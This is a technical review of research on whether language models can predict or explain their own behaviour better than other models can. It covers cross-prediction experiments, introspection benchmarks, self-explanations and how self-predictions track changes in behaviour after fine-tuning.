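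Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measured self-knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. They used two 12-billion-weight models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. On the TriviaQA test set, model A correctly answered 650 questions that model B got wrong, and the reverse was true for 826 questions.

| | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
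|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident about the questions it got right, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. If the estimates reflected only shared difficulty, both models would have been more confident about the same group of questions. However, each model had trained on its own record, and another model might have learned the same things from that record.

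The team therefore trained both models on both records, which makes this a true cross-prediction experiment:

| Predictor | AUROC predicting A | AUROC predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted itself better than A did, by 0.026, but A was no better than B at predicting A. The calculation used earlier for GPT-4o and Llama gives an average self-prediction bonus of 0.013. Results were similar for the subset of questions on which the two models differed. Binder and colleagues call the findings "mixed but generally positive", which seems fair, although the advantage is small. The two models had a lot in common, including some of their training data, so a less similar model might have predicted them less well.

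### Larger tests with unrelated models

Two years later, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) gave predictors both the question and the proposed answer. Mistral 7B was better than Meta's LLaMA-2 7B at judging whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that what the models learn about uncertainty is probably not specific to one model, but Mistral may also have been able to answer more of the questions correctly.

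Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the comparison in both directions and with many more models. The target models answered MMLU questions in free text, and a judge model with the correct answers graded them. Each predictor trained on about 10,000 graded questions and then estimated the chance of a correct answer on about 3,500 new ones. These are the results for the two largest models:

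| Target | Predictor | Question only: accuracy | Question only: AUROC | With response: accuracy | With response: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |

Xiao and colleagues take the near-equal accuracies in the question-only test as evidence against self-knowledge. But Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so these accuracies are all close to what always predicting "correct" would give. AUROC is more useful here because a constant prediction scores only 0.5. All four predictors scored much higher than that.

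The self-prediction bonus, calculated from AUROC for each pair that Xiao and colleagues tested in this way, changes sign when the predictors see the response:

| Pair | Question only | With response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | +0.013 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.009 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | +0.005 | |

The positive bonuses are about the size of the one from 2022, but too small to rely on. With 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01. Results also vary between runs. Llama-3.1-8B's question-only accuracy at predicting itself is 69.4% in one set of results and 67.7% in another. In other question-only tests, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-27B each predicted themselves more accurately than any outsider did, but only by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

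A plausible explanation for the negative bonuses is that a model judging another model's answer can compare it with the answer it would have given, and a difference suggests that the answer may be wrong. It has no such check on its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues also suspected that models might be overconfident about their own answers.

Knowledge of the subject can outweigh any advantage a model has in predicting itself. When the predicting models could see the response, Google's Gemma3-4B judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while the larger Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-27B judged those answers with 81.7% and 83.1% accuracy.

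### One predictor trained on many models

If a model has so little advantage in predicting its own correctness, one outside model might be able to predict correctness for many models. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the MMLU records of eight models and called it a *generalized correctness model*. Its input was the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote the response. For comparison, they trained other copies on one model's record each.

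| Target | Predictor trained on this target only | Predictor trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.1% | 82.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 79.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (self-prediction) | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| *Average of all eight targets* | *80.7%* | *82.9%* |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 87.3% | 87.1% |

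The general predictor was more accurate for all eight targets. Although it is far smaller than Llama3-70B, it also predicted that model more accurately than Llama3-70B had predicted itself after training on itself (80.7%). The extra records improved Qwen3-8B's predictions of itself about as much as its predictions of the others.

The general predictor had eight times as many examples as each specific one, so part of its lead could come from longer training. Xiao and colleagues checked this for Llama-3.1-8B by training both kinds of predictor until they stopped improving. The general one still did better, at 84.5% against 82.2%. It also had more records to learn from, so this result doesn't rule out privileged access under equal data. But an auditor with records from several models may not need the target's help.

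The general predictor transferred well to new models. On Phi-3-mini, it beat a predictor trained on that model's own record, although its training had included none of Phi-3-mini's answers. It transferred less well to new questions. On TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on that dataset (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its accuracy was lower (82.8% against 84.4%) because its probabilities were too high or too low. Adjusting them with 5% of the TriviaQA data closed the accuracy gap. General predictors trained on Spider, a test of turning English questions into database queries, also beat predictors trained on a single model.

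### Difficulty, wording and knowledge of the target

A predictor can do well because it recognises hard questions, because the wording of an answer gives it away, or because it knows something about the particular target. Xiao and colleagues measured what each kind of input adds by withholding parts of it. The accuracies below are for predicting Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the predictor sees | Trained on this target only | Trained on eight models |
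|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.4% | 72.0% |
| Question and chosen option | 74.5% | 78.9% |
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 82.0% |

Showing the predictor the chosen option adds 4 to 7 points, mostly because the predictor can check that option against what it knows. Showing it the full response adds another 3 to 5. Xiao and colleagues attribute this second gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But the responses average 198 tokens and often include reasoning, so the predictor may also be finding mistakes in it.

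The team then removed the target's name from the input to the general predictor that saw only the question and the chosen option. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, and AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Knowing which model gave the answer therefore helps a little, but the predictor learned to use the name from records, without access to the target.

Kapoor and colleagues isolated difficulty differently, by replacing the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but keeping the labels for whether the original answers were right. A predictor trained on these data can learn which questions the target tends to get wrong, but not how to tell a good answer from a bad one. It did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) likewise reports that models' awareness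 of their own knowledge contributes much less to predicting hallucinations than earlier work suggested, once cues in the question are taken into account.

The experiments control for these sources to different degrees:

| Comparison | Difficulty | Wording | Knowledge of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, questions only one model gets right | Shared difficulty can't explain the result | Not visible | Tested, but the training record could supply it |
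| Kadavath and colleagues, both models trained on both records | Same questions for both | Not visible | Tested against an outsider |
| Kapoor and colleagues, incorrect answers in training | Main remaining source | Real answers removed | Record could still supply it |
| Xiao and colleagues, question only | Same questions for both | Not visible | Tested against an outsider |
| Xiao and colleagues, full response | Same questions for both | Same wording for both | Mixed with knowledge of the subject |
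| Xiao and colleagues, name removed | Unchanged | Only the option is visible | Partly removed |

Giving both predictors the same questions doesn't make them equally good at judging difficulty.

### Questions on which models differ

A model's advantage in predicting its own correctness can be hidden when other models find the same questions hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of similar-sized models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Another model can therefore predict the target's correctness well by predicting its own, so the target's advantage may show up only where the two differ, as in the earlier example of twin models. On questions that only one of the two models got right, classifiers that read the target's internal activations predicted its correctness slightly better than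 classifiers that read another model's, but only when the questions were factual.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for the same kind of advantage by asking 20 models whether they could answer each question, without training them to predict this. They checked pairs of models to see whether the more confident one did better on a given question. The correlation was only 0.037 on general-knowledge questions, and it disappeared when they compared models of similar overall accuracy. On one mathematics benchmark, it was 0.072 and remained in that comparison, but some models solved the problems before stating their confidence.

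Moran and Whiting also compared the target's confidence, averaged over 20 samples, with the average confidence of all the models. The group average predicted the target's success better in six of seven cases. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.742 for the group and 0.630 for GPT-4o itself. The target may still have had some private information, because averaging different models cancels some of their individual errors, which averaging repeated samples from one model can't do. A simple statistical classifier, trained on the target's record using only surface features of the question, at least matched the target's confidence on three of the six benchmarks. None of the outside predictors was a language model trained on the target's record, so the study doesn't show how well such a model would do.

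Xiao and colleagues could get closer to an answer by scoring their question-only predictors on questions that only one of the two models gets right. If the models differ on 20% of MMLU questions, the test set contains about 700 of these. That would be enough to detect a lead of about 5 points for the target, but not 1 or 2.

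## Do models have the advantage without training for it?

Some models seem to have a small advantage without being trained to predict themselves. In 2024, models without this training predicted themselves poorly. Two papers from 2026 report that newer models predict or explain their own behaviour better than their peers do, but a 2025 test found that models judge their own sampling temperature no better than other models can. The outside models in these tests were not trained on the target's outputs, and they might have matched any advantage if they had been.

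### The 2024 models before training

Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted itself with 32.6% accuracy before self-prediction training and 49.4% afterwards. Before training, GPT-4o was the only one of the four models to beat the most-common-answer baseline, and only slightly. The team takes this as evidence that the models' advantage after training didn't come from facts they had already memorised about themselves.

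The scores are low partly because untrained models gave no usable answer to about half of the hypothetical questions. Some replied that a language model can't predict what it would have said, and others gave a whole word when only one character was needed. These counted as errors, whereas the baseline always gives a usable answer. GPT-4o scored 32.6%, so if it gave usable answers to only half of the questions, it was right on about 65% of those. It may have answered mostly the easier ones, so the 65% doesn't mean that training made it worse, but 32.6% probably understates what it could predict.

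Another comparison largely avoids this problem. The team checked whether each untrained model's predictions matched its own behaviour better than the other models' behaviour. Refusals lower the match by about the same amount in both cases. Llama's and GPT-4o's predictions matched their own behaviour better, but for most models the difference was not notable.

### Newer models predicting themselves

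Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested newer models with a set of tasks called Introspect-Bench. They define a model's "policy" as the function that gives its probabilities for the next word after any text. *Policy introspection* is a model's ability to accurately compute a property of its own policy without first writing out the behaviour. The benchmark doesn't test what they call *mechanistic introspection*, which also covers a model's weights and internal activity.

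The team divides policy introspection into three kinds. Short-term introspection is about the next few words, long-term introspection is about the outcome of a long response, and inverse introspection works backwards from an output to the input that produced it.

| Task | Kind | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-th word | Short-term | Name a given word of the answer it would write | 200 |
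| Ethical dilemma | Long-term | Predict the probabilities it would give two options after reasoning step by step | 196 |
| Prompt reconstruction | Inverse | Pick the prompt that produced a response from several paraphrases | 200 |
| Heads Up | Inverse | Write ten clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 200 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas. The team kept those on which three judge models clearly disagreed, so that a predictor couldn't succeed by choosing an obviously right answer.

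Naphade and colleagues compared how well each model predicted itself with how well its peers predicted it. They report that self-predictions generally scored higher (p = 0.021) and conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies. The models included GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

If every model predicts itself and every other model, differences in skill and predictability cancel in the group averages, as they did for GPT-4o and Llama. The paper describes its method as averaging over all the other models, but the caption of its main chart refers to an average of the best-scoring ones, and differences in skill would not cancel in that average.

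The size of the advantage is harder to establish. The paper's results table has a row for each of ten models and another labelled "Self Introspection", which the text doesn't explain. It can't be the average of the other rows, since the numbers don't match. The most natural reading is that the model rows show how well each model predicts the group, and the extra row shows how well models predict themselves on average. On that reading, the margins are as follows:

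| Task | Average of the ten model rows | "Self Introspection" row | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-th word | 52.34% | 54.55% | +2.21 |
| Ethical dilemma | 62.45% | 68.69% | +6.24 |
| Prompt reconstruction | 43.42% | 39.07% | −4.35 |
| Heads Up | 95.31% | 94.43% | −0.88 |
| *All four tasks* | *63.38%* | *64.19%* | *+0.81* |

The advantage would then come from the two forecasting tasks, mostly the dilemmas. On prompt reconstruction, models would be worse than their peers at recognising the prompts behind their own responses. Scores on that task are low in any case. The paper describes five candidate prompts, but the version it prints lists three, and guessing among those would be right 33% of the time. Heads Up provides little evidence either way because almost every model scores above 90%.

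The peers may also not have known that they were supposed to predict another model. The prompts in the paper ask which word "you will output" or state that "I generated the following text", and the paper gives no separate version for peers. If the peers got the same prompts, the comparison would measure whether a model's forecast of itself fits its behaviour better than its peers' forecasts of themselves do. That is a reasonable test of whether self-predictions are specific to the model, but it doesn't show how well the peers could predict the target if asked to.

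Naphade and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the dilemmas without using peers. They compared the probabilities it gave immediately, the probabilities it gave after reasoning, and its forecast of what it would say after reasoning. The forecast was much closer than the immediate probabilities to those it gave after reasoning. They consider this definitive evidence that models have access to their long-term behaviour.

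A simpler explanation is that asking for a forecast makes the model more cautious. If the model gives one option 95% immediately but 70% after reasoning, a forecast of 65% would be far closer to the reasoned answer than the immediate answer was. The model could reach that forecast just by assuming that longer thought leads to less extreme answers. The immediate answer would be about 0.32 from the reasoned one on the team's measure of distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the forecast about 0.006. The team's own account, that the forecasting prompt leads the model to consider the dilemma more broadly, also fits this explanation. Asking a peer to forecast GPT-5.2's reasoned answers would show whether the forecast requires any knowledge of GPT-5.2.

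### Do a model's own explanations help others predict it?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses explanations instead of direct predictions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The target answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer. For example, it decides whether a patient described by age, blood pressure and other features has heart disease.
2. A separate predictor model sees the question, the answer, and a related question in which one or two features differ. It forecasts the target's answer to the related question.
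3. The predictor makes the forecast again, this time with the target's explanation.
4. The researchers compare both forecasts with the target's actual answer.

The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This was 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, a normalized gain of 34.7%. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

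To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced the target's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The targets were up to three of the best models in each family, and the predictors all came from outside the explainer's family.

| Target's family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from outside explanation | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
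| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Some differences don't match the rounded gains exactly. The advantage appears in every family, but it is small. Without explanations, the predictors were right a little over 70% of the time, so a 3-point difference in normalized gain equals less than one percentage point of accuracy. Outside explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain that the target's own explanations did.

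One reason may be that explanations of any kind correct a common error. Without an explanation, predictors often expected the target to change its answer when it didn't. The predictor gpt-oss-20b made this error in 35.4% of the cases where the target kept its answer, compared with 18.2% with the target's own explanation. An outsider's explanation could correct much of this error even if it contained nothing specific to the target.

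The paper warns that a model may also benefit from seeing its own reasoning trace, the working that many recent models write before they answer. A model that can reread its working doesn't need deeper self-knowledge to explain its answer. The Gemma 3 models are the only ones in the comparison that don't produce a trace, and their own explanations still did better, by 1.7 points. The researchers treat this as evidence of introspection. But it is the smallest of the five advantages, and it shrinks to 0.8 points (0.1 to 1.4) when the comparison includes every model in the family.

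Another experiment gives stronger support. The researchers swapped explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Claude's own explanations led by 3.4 points (1.7 to 4.9) and GPT-5.2's by 8.9 (4.5 to 13.2). Turning reasoning on raised Claude's lead to between 4.9 and 6.5 points but didn't raise GPT-5.2's. So the reasoning trace can account for at most part of Claude's advantage.

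The more serious problem is that the outside model explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's, and never tried to explain the target. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee a longer tenure and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got the target's answer right when given its own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

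This shows that the target's explanation contained something true about how it decides, but not that an outsider couldn't have found this out. Someone who had seen GPT-5.2 assess a few hundred employees could probably work out that it gives tenure a lot of weight, perhaps with a simple regression. The outside models had no record of the target's answers, so the paper goes too far in concluding that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs.

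### Can a model judge its own sampling temperature?

A setting such as the sampling temperature allows a different sort of test, because it can change between conversations, so the model can't have memorised it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini models to write some text and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. They present cases in which a model judged correctly and argue that these are minimal examples of introspection. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They accept that the model has no direct access to the temperature and infers it from the text it has written.

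Song and colleagues object that anyone else could make the same inference. Their 2025 paper, which defines privileged access by the amount of computation required, compares it to a person who learns they have a fever from a thermometer that someone else used on them while they slept. The person's report is accurate, and the fever caused it, but anyone who saw the thermometer could have reported the same thing.

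They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote a factual, a "crazy" or an unspecified sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged its temperature. They ran every prompt three times at each temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

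The team then asked all four models to judge the temperature of each sentence written at 0.5 or below, or at 1.5 or above. The prompt included the sentence and the kind of sentence that had been requested. Models were no more accurate about their own temperature than other models were, and no model did better than chance.

Because all the scores were at chance, the test can't show whether the target would keep an advantage on a task that models can do. It is also weak evidence about predicting choices, because a model's preference between two options comes from its weights, whereas temperature only affects how the software picks words from the probabilities the model has computed.

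Still, the models had a possible source of private information. At a high temperature, sampling more often picks words that the model gave a low probability. When a model rereads its own sentence, it recomputes those probabilities, while another model reading the sentence can compute only its own. The untrained models either didn't use this signal or couldn't turn it into an accurate answer. Training them on sentences with known temperatures would help show whether they can learn to use it.

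### What could an outsider have learned?

An untrained peer has no information about the target's habits, many of which are easy to learn. Suppose a target names the main character of its stories Elara 60% of the time, while a peer usually uses Mara. When both predict the name in the target's next story, the target predicts Elara and is right 60% of the time, while the peer predicts Mara and is almost always wrong. Given a dozen of the target's stories, the peer would predict Elara too, and the gap would disappear, because the target's advantage came from a habit that was plain from its outputs.

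The advantages in Introspect-Bench and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* could be of this kind. Naphade and colleagues left the models untrained to isolate introspection. That makes sense for the target, because training might give it an ability it didn't have. But untrained peers lack the evidence they would need to predict the target.

This evidence might not have closed the gaps. Records of the targets' behaviour were enough for Claude Sonnet 4 in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, but more examples hardly improved GPT-4o's predictions of Llama in 2024. Binder and colleagues also report that self-prediction training raised accuracy much more than cross-prediction training did, so training both models can widen a gap as well as narrow it.

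A fairer test would leave the target as it is and train only the outsider. For the explanation study, researchers could show an outside model several hundred of the target's answers, ask it to explain a new one, and measure how much that explanation helps the predictors. If the target's own explanations still helped more after additional answers had stopped improving the outsider's, that would be good evidence of an advantage that doesn't depend on self-prediction training. If the outsider caught up, an auditor could get equally useful explanations from the target's recorded answers.

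## How could a model predict itself, and does the prediction follow when its behaviour changes?

A model probably predicts itself by working out the answer it would give and then identifying the requested property of that answer, all before it outputs anything. The evidence is mostly indirect, but this explanation fits the kinds of question on which models fail. It also fits the finding that when further training changes a model's behaviour, the model's predictions tend to change to match, even if that training included no questions about the new behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether this process is introspection, mainly because a model could do it without representing its own states as such.

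### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues illustrate the self-simulation hypothesis with a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount". The model has to name the second character of the continuation it would give. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each building on the results of the one before, and the last layer gives the probabilities of the next token. On this hypothesis, the prediction has four steps:

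1. The early layers process the unfinished sentence and the question about it.
2. By some middle layer, the model has computed the continuation it would normally give, "Fuji".
3. Later layers apply the question to that word and find its second character, "u".
4. The model outputs "u" without ever having written "Fuji".

Binder and colleagues present this as speculation and did not look inside their models to check it, but it can be tested through behaviour. If step 2 uses the same machinery as ordinary answering, a model should predict itself badly when its answer takes many steps to produce, and training that changes its answers should also change its predictions. A surrogate that works this way should make most of its errors where its own answer differs from the target's, as the 2024 surrogates did.

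Step 3 requires some skill of its own, which GPT-3.5 may have lacked.

### Why long answers are harder

A model writes a film review one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To predict the review's sentiment by simulation, it would have to run through hundreds of these steps in a single pass. Binder and colleagues found that their models could not do this. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response.

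The drop in accuracy after the first word of an answer also fits this explanation. A model can compute the first word in a single pass, but the second word depends on the first.

We would expect these failures if models predict themselves by self-simulation, but they don't prove it. Long outputs may simply be harder for any model to predict, because a small difference early in a story can change everything after it. A cleaner test would keep the property the same and vary only the length. Researchers could ask for film reviews of five, fifty and five hundred words and check whether models get steadily worse at predicting the sentiment as the reviews get longer.

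The failures do count against another possible mechanism, in which a model looks up stored facts about its tendencies, such as a dislike of violent films.

### Attention in Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues claim that models can predict the outcome of long reasoning without simulating all of it. They looked for the mechanism in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by comparing an immediate run, in which the model answered an ethical dilemma at once, with a forecasting run, in which it predicted the answer it would give after reasoning.

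The team first used the logit lens, which shows what a model would output if processing stopped at a given layer. The two runs diverged at layer 60. The team then examined attention at that layer, meaning how strongly the last token draws on itself and on each earlier token. Attention was more spread out in the forecasting run, which the team calls *attention diffusion*. The last token's attention to itself was 0.008, compared with 0.059 in the immediate run. Copying the forecasting run's attention pattern into the immediate run produced 23.9% of the difference between the two answers.

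The copying experiment is causal evidence that attention at layer 60 contributes to the shift between the two answers, but it leaves about three-quarters of the shift unexplained. It also doesn't show that the model has computed what it would conclude after reasoning. Greater caution might produce the same pattern, and it is also the simpler explanation for GPT-5.2's forecasts.

Some of the spreading may also occur because the forecasting prompt is longer than the immediate one, which gives the last token more text to attend to. The average difference in entropy, the measure of spread, was 0.53. If the paper uses natural logarithms, spreading attention evenly over 70% more tokens would raise entropy by the same amount. The extra instructions probably don't lengthen the prompt by that much, but they could account for part of the difference. A forecasting prompt about someone else's decision,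 matched for length, would be a better comparison. Since the team examined only the dilemmas, we can learn little from attention diffusion about how a model predicts a second character.

### Changing a model's behaviour

If a self-trained model had memorised facts about its behaviour, its predictions should go out of date when the behaviour changes. If it simulates its answers, they should change along with the answers. Binder and colleagues tested this in three steps:

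1. They took the GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself.
2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training contained no hypothetical questions.
3. They asked it hypothetical questions about new prompts on which its answers had changed.

Suppose the model used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China". If asked for the second character of the country it would name, it should say "h" if it predicts its new behaviour and "o" if it predicts the old. After its behaviour changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. GPT-4's results were similar, but GPT-3.5's were weaker, and Binder and colleagues found no clear evidence of introspection in that model.

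The predictions only partly followed the change. At least 43% of them matched neither the old behaviour nor the new. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself before the change, but that figure covers all the held-out prompts, while this test used only those where the answer changed. The model may have no strong preference on these prompts, which would make them harder to predict.

Binder and colleagues argue that another model given the same training data would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts, so the new behaviour would be hard to predict from the data. They did not test this with a surrogate. The 1,000 answers all came from Claude and may push any model trained on them in a similar direction. One could fine-tune a surrogate, already trained on GPT-4o's old records, on the same 1,000 answers and measure how well it predicts the changed GPT-4o. If it also scored about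 35%, GPT-4o's own score would show little about self-knowledge.

Binder and colleagues checked whether self-prediction training had just made the models more predictable. A model that answers "Japan" to nearly every list of countries is easy to predict. They resampled the prompts so that the trained and untrained models' answers had similar entropy (were about equally varied), and the results held. This check doesn't rule out that a model had learned to follow a simple rule, such as repeating the last item in a list, which can produce answers as varied as the lists. They reply that a capable surrogate would have learned such a rule too. That is a good answer for the main experiment, but the behaviour-change experiment had no surrogate.

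Naphade and colleagues report a smaller test with a similar result. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with particular words, drawn from 50 random labels. They asked it questions it had not seen in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?", and found that it had learned to name the right labels. However, they restricted its output to the 50 labels, so it could answer questions about its first word correctly by repeating the label it had been trained to give.

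### Fixed labels and a moving target

Training a model to predict itself also changes its behaviour, so the training answers gradually become outdated. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied whether the trained model describes the original behaviour recorded in its training data or its current behaviour.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and multiple-choice questions with a hint. As in the earlier hint experiment by Li's team, which included some of the same researchers, the model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to which letter. The team recorded the original model's answers once and never updated them. To limit how far the behaviour moved, they added a penalty, so that training minimised

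explanation error + *λ* × drift.

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the current ones, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With *λ* = 1, the model's behaviour still changed somewhat, and its explanations changed with it. When its current behaviour and the training labels implied different explanations, it gave the one that fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time.

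The same thing happened on two other tasks. The figure was 82% when the question was whether an added instruction would change the model's verdict on a personal conflict described on Reddit, and 63% when it was whether a user's stated role, such as sex-education teacher, would change the model's decision to refuse a request. A refusal is a property of a long response, but it may depend mostly on the opening words, so the refusal result doesn't conflict much with the failures on film reviews.

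Guo and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's behaviour had become easier for any model to explain. They trained a second copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the first trained model, and used the penalty to pull the copy's answers towards the first model's. This second model is a very close same-base surrogate.

| Explainer | Source of its training labels | Behaviour it explains | Correct |
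|---|---|---|---|
| First trained Qwen | Original Qwen | Its own | About 88% |
| First trained Qwen | Original Qwen | Original Qwen's | 78.5% |
| Second trained Qwen | First trained Qwen | First trained Qwen's | 78.5% |

The first model explained its own behaviour about 9.5 points better than the second model did, although only the second had learned from records of that behaviour. This is close to the test with near-identical models proposed earlier, except that the team didn't swap the models' roles. It is the best evidence so far that being the target model gives an advantage that a closely related model lacks.

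The first model's advantage may still come from simply basing its explanations on its own answers. The second model's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than the behaviour it had learned to explain, just as the 2024 surrogates' predictions did. Both models therefore seem to have used their own answers, which helped only the first because it was explaining itself. In this format, a correct explanation mostly requires naming the letter the model would choose without the hint. The result also covers only one task and one amount of training, so a surrogate trained on more records might do as well as the first model.

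This could also explain why close relatives did as well as the target in Li's experiment on internal features. The explainer in that experiment received the feature it had to describe, so the target would not have benefited from reading off its own answer.

### When do explanations follow behaviour?

Without the penalty, the model instead described its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. Its behaviour also drifted much further from the original. By the end of training, both its answer with the hint and its answer without it matched the original model's on only about 54% of questions, compared with 86% when the penalty applied. Even a weak penalty (*λ* of 0.005) was enough for explanations to follow the current behaviour.

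Guo and colleagues suggest that the training labels have to agree with the model's current behaviour often enough. This makes sense if the model is learning to report its own answers, because training reinforces this only when the labels match those answers. If few of them match, the model needs some other way to produce the labels.

To test the idea, the team rewrote the labels at every training step so that a fixed share agreed with the model's current behaviour and the rest were random wrong answers. The model's explanations followed its behaviour when at least 70% of the labels agreed, but their accuracy collapsed at 60% or less. The model's similarity to its original version stayed roughly constant, so the labels' agreement with its current behaviour mattered more than this similarity.

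Other results don't fit so well. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agree with explanations of Qwen on only 53% of questions. Qwen still explained itself better than it explained Llama, with 69% accuracy on itself. They welcome this because one set of labels might serve several similar models. But anyone trying to build a surrogate faces the same problem as in 2024, which is that a model trained to predict another model mostly learns to describe itself.

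Higher learning rates also made the model drift further from its training labels, but explanations followed current behaviour more strongly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this counts against their hypothesis and that other factors are probably involved.

When the team fine-tuned with low-rank adapters instead of adjusting all the weights, explanations followed current behaviour only at ranks of 96 and above. This may explain a difference in Binder and colleagues' 2024 results. Llama, which they trained at rank 32, predicted its original and current behaviour equally well, while GPT-4o predicted its current behaviour better. But we don't know OpenAI's fine-tuning method, so we can't tell whether the adapters made the difference.

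### Do answering and predicting share a mechanism?

Guo and colleagues looked for signs that the same computation produces the trained Qwen's answers and its explanations. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations from one question to the other, one layer and token at a time, once while the model was answering and once while it was explaining. They then measured how much each copied activation shifted the answer and the explanation.

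In the model trained with the penalty, activations that affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. So answering and explaining relied most on the same activations in the model whose explanations followed its behaviour.

This is the most direct evidence for self-simulation, but it concerns the answer the model gives when it sees the hint. To explain itself by simulation, the model also has to compute the answer it would give without the hint. When the team repeated the analysis for that answer, they found a correlation only when they copied activations from a question where the hint mattered to one where it didn't. They can't explain the asymmetry. The effects were also smaller, perhaps because the copied tokens no longer matched between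 the two questions.

### Can training hold the target still?

Li and colleagues trained a separate copy to explain the original, so the model being explained didn't change during training. Another approach is to penalise drift, which Karvonen and colleagues also did to preserve a target's behaviour in their work on edited prompts. Guo's results show that a penalty reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it.

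Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tried a stricter method. They trained small models, mainly Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, to report internal signals, such as how active a particular neuron is on a particular word. In one version, they switched the low-rank adapters off while the model read the text and back on for the question about it, so the signal the model had to report was exactly the one in the original model.

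Tang and colleagues tested whether the reports depended on the signal itself. If a neuron is usually active on the names of cities, a model could report its activity quite accurately from the city names in the text, without using the neuron's value. They call this *causal bypass*. To detect it, they replaced the neuron's value while the model was running and checked whether the report changed to match.

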